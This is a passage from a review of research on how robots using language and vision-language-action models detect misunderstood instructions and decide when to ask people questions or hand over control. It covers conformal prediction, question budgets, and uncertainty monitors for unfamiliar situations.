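The 85 per cent is an average over all cases, so if a requirement nobody listed matters in 10 cases out of 100, the robot could get all ten wrong and still meet its target. The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases, for instance when a robot calibrated in an office kitchen moves into a home. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases with the person it will serve, who would state her true intentions. But she could not label a preference she has never noticed.

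They also assume that the text given to the language model describes everything relevant in the scene, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. People may answer incorrectly if the question is hard, so Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose questions partly by how easily people can answer them.

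In one KnowNo experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the language model was given only some of these preferences. Its plan was right in 41 per cent of trials without help and 76 per cent with KnowNo, against a target of 75. To reach that rate, the robot asked for help in 92 per cent of trials and at 58 per cent of steps. A simpler method, which kept adding the highest-scoring options until their total score passed a set level, needed help in every trial to reach the same success rate.

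These results show that asking helps when someone always answers correctly. They are weaker evidence that the robot can tell when it has misread a person, because a robot that asks in nearly every trial does not need to judge well when to ask. Later work fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, but one example, *CoFineLLM* (2025), still relies on past scenarios labelled with the correct plans.

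### A limit on questions

A robot that helps somebody all day has to ration its questions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated household robot that watches a person begin an activity and works out what help she needs. A language model that can also process images proposes several possible intents, and a smaller trained model filters them. Another trained component, the "ask head", decides whether to ask her what she intends. The robot then repeats these steps for the concrete tasks that would help her, and may ask again. Each question uses up part of a daily budget, whose size the paper does not state. Once the budget is gone, the robot has to act on its best guess.

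In the main version, the robot learns when to ask by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for rightly acting without a question and −1 for wrongly doing so. A necessary question earns 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of asking, and an unnecessary one earns −*c*. If *p* is the probability that acting without a question would be wrong, asking earns *p* − *c* on average and acting earns 1 − 2*p*. Leaving aside effects on later steps, asking is therefore better only if

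$$p > \frac{1+c}{3}$$

With *c* at 0.2, the robot should ask when the risk of a mistake exceeds 40 per cent. Even with no penalty for questions, it should act without asking unless the risk exceeds one in three. That threshold is tolerable if the mistake is fetching the wrong book but not if it is spilling coffee on a laptop, and this reward scores both mistakes the same. Another version lets designers set the penalty for an error separately. If that penalty is twenty times the penalty for a question, the robot should ask once the risk exceeds 5 per cent.

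This second version also learns from cases in which every intent the robot had kept was wrong, so it comes close to learning directly to recognise when none of its explanations fits. But the training labels come from a judge that compares the robot's choices with what the simulated person needed. In a real home, somebody would have to provide that feedback.

He and colleagues tested the robots with ten simulated people in five simulated homes. Each day had twelve hourly steps. A run lasted either five days with one person or nine day-long segments that rotated between three people. In the easier setting, the robot saw the first of three pick-and-place tasks and read a description of it. In the harder setting, it saw only a video of the first of five less restricted tasks. The baselines included a robot that never asked and others that answered directly from a prompt or after fine-tuning.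 The researchers also compared eight ways of deciding when to ask, ranging from a single prompt to reinforcement learning.

The paper plots its results as curves and gives no table of accuracies. Robots that could ask questions generally identified intents and tasks better than those that could not, most clearly in the harder setting. A robot prompted with two examples of when to ask identified tasks accurately but asked the most questions. The reinforcement-learning version achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions, and often asked more at the start than later.

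The researchers weigh accuracy against interruptions by dividing accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. Over a twelve-step day, a robot that never asks and is right six times scores 0.5. One that asks four questions and is right nine times scores about 0.56. One that asks twelve questions and is always right scores 0.5, so by this measure it is no better than the robot that never asks and is wrong half the time. Many people would probably disagree, especially when mistakes cause damage.

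Asking also looks better in this study than it might in a home, because the simulated person always replied with her true intent and the robot replaced its guess with her answer. The simulated people's routines were fairly realistic. In an earlier validation, their intentions had a semantic similarity of 0.81 to those of the real people they were modelled on, compared with 0.55 when a language model had no personal profile. But that doesn't show how a real person would answer a robot that had already asked her three questions that day.

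### Networks that output motion

Unlike KnowNo and PACT, a vision-language-action model does not choose between actions described in words, and it may hardly use the instruction at all. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports tests of such models with empty and wrong instructions. Without any instruction, one model, π0.5, completed 31.6 per cent of attempts in a set of simulated tasks where the scene made the aim fairly clear, and 5.8 per cent in a more ambiguous set. With the right instruction, it exceeded 90 per cent in both. Models differ a great deal, though, and another failed all 500 attempts without an instruction.

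A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the network's late layers with over 99 per cent accuracy, even where the instruction made little difference to the robot's movement. A network can therefore contain the information that an instruction is missing or wrong while the robot moves much as it would with a correct one.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use a network's internal state to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. They compare its representation of the current images, instruction and arm position with those from its training demonstrations. If there were only one demonstration, at distance *d*, their score would be approximately

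$$u = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades. The score is 0 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. The full version combines all the demonstrations and needs no examples of failure.

In simulation, the researchers changed the instruction partway through a task and checked whether the score rose. They report the probability that a changed case scores higher than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 0.5. For one version of the score, this probability was 0.88 when the robot received another task's instruction, 0.83 when the new instruction contained "do not", and 0.97 when the instruction was heavily reworded but kept its meaning.

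The warning about the paraphrase was useful, because the network succeeded only 13 per cent of the time when a task began with a paraphrase, compared with 79 per cent under normal conditions. But the score measures only how familiar the words are, so it could stay low when the robot misunderstands an ordinary instruction at an ordinary table and carries someone's coffee over their laptop. Keller and colleagues stress that the network can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. On the standard tasks, the number of demonstrations the network had received for each task predicted its success at least as well as any of the scores.

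They also tried to predict success from the language part's uncertainty about its next word, but the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that a language model's confidence is a poor direct measure of misunderstanding, at least in the small network they used. When their own score was high, the system handed the task to a stronger network before starting, as a stand-in for human help. They did not test a robot that slowed down, stopped or asked a person.

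Three other monitors are designed to detect when a task is failing, not when the robot has misread a person's intention. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals and needs no recordings of failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that measures how much a network's outputs disagree after small changes to its weights. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor for unknown failures in robots that generate their movements. These monitors may miss the mistake when a robot smoothly puts the cup in the wrong place.

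A detector also needs a response to trigger. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a monitor that finds an error can halt the robot so that a user can intervene. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers set the response and its deadline in advance, because an alarm is useless if it comes too late to intervene safely.

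### Separating a misunderstanding from an inability

When none of a robot's possible movements looks right, the robot may have misunderstood the person, or it may understand her but be unable to do what she wants. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, try to tell these cases apart. Their robot generates ten possible movements and uses a learned model to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results, and another chooses the description that best matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then determines which options to keep.

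If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movement, and it later learns from the correction. This is one of the few methods for motion-generating networks that let a robot ask a question when it is unsure what the person wants. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes another system that asks before it moves, for instance when somebody wants "the mug" and there are several.

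Yuan and colleagues tested a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. In the cup task, choosing movements without calibration raised success by 45 per cent for clear instructions but only 15 per cent for ambiguous ones, because the vision-language model was overconfident. Adding calibration and questions raised success in the ambiguous cases by another 15 per cent, which is probably three extra successes, given 20 trials of each kind. With this method, people steered the arm for 6 per cent of the time in the cup task, compared with 10 per cent when they stepped in whenever they saw fit and 16 per cent when disagreement between networks triggered a request for help. The researchers counted each question as a single time step, which makes asking seem to take very little time.

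The guarantee assumes that the descriptions are faithful to what would happen. A description such as "the robot puts the cup in the clean bin" leaves out how far the cup tilts. If the person cares about the tilt, the model that reads the description cannot detect that the movement is wrong. Any detail the descriptions omit is missing in much the same way as a feature that nobody wrote.

### Does background knowledge help?

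Language models contain a great deal of information about what people usually want. In the KnowNo kitchen experiment, PaLM-2L chose a correct plan in 62 per cent of cases without help, although the instructions contained deliberate ambiguities. Resolving some of these required common sense, such as knowing which bowl is safe in a microwave. A robot with three handwritten features could not have done this, so background knowledge must reduce the number of requirements that a robot misses.

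It also makes some of the remaining mistakes harder to notice. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a person asks a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of her dominant hand, and all the robot's sampled movements use the right-hand hole. A vision-language model strongly favours the right-hand option and does not account for the possibility that she is left-handed. Its explanation is plausible because most people are right-handed. If 90 per cent of users are right-handed, a robot could use the right-hand hole every time and exceed a target success rate of 85 per cent while failing every left-handed user.

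A language model's wrong explanation of what a person wants fits because it is typical, whereas a wrong explanation in a large hypothesis space can fit by accident. The typical explanation fails people with unusual preferences, who most need the robot to notice the mistake.

*CLARA* (2026) reports the same overconfidence more generally. Without guidance, large vision-language models overestimated how well they understood vague commands, and the results were often far from what people wanted. The paper leaves tests on robots moving in real surroundings to future work. Some robot systems are designed to fill in missing information themselves. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one system that handles missing spatial information by first answering where the target is relative to the robot, and another that instead learns to ask for missing details.

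The same knowledge can make a robot less confident if it has to consider alternatives. Yuan and colleagues ask the model to list the intents θ that a person might have, with a probability for each, and then to judge the options separately for every intent:

$$P(\text{option}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{option}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\text{instruction})$$

If the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person being right-handed and every sampled movement uses the right-hand hole, "none of the above" now receives about 10 per cent. With a threshold below that, the robot keeps both options and asks. If she says she is left-handed, only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot asks her to show it the movement. Across the three tasks, this method gave the best balance between keeping the correct options and avoiding needless questions. Prompting the model to reason step by step worked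 worse, because it often made the robot ask nearly every time and, in other versions, drop correct options.

The threshold was low enough partly because of how the researchers labelled their calibration cases. Half of the 80 instructions were ambiguous, and for these the robot had to keep every acceptable option, so somebody had to recognise each ambiguity beforehand. The test instructions came from the same distribution. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn to be uncertain about ambiguities its designers know of, but it does not show that the robot would be uncertain about a requirement nobody had considered.

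Background knowledge is therefore most useful for requirements that many people share. For personal requirements, a robot can use it to decide what to ask about. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household robot that might ask, "Is there anything special I should know about cleaning this cup?" General knowledge about cups could suggest that question, but the robot would have to learn from the person that she uses this cup only for water.
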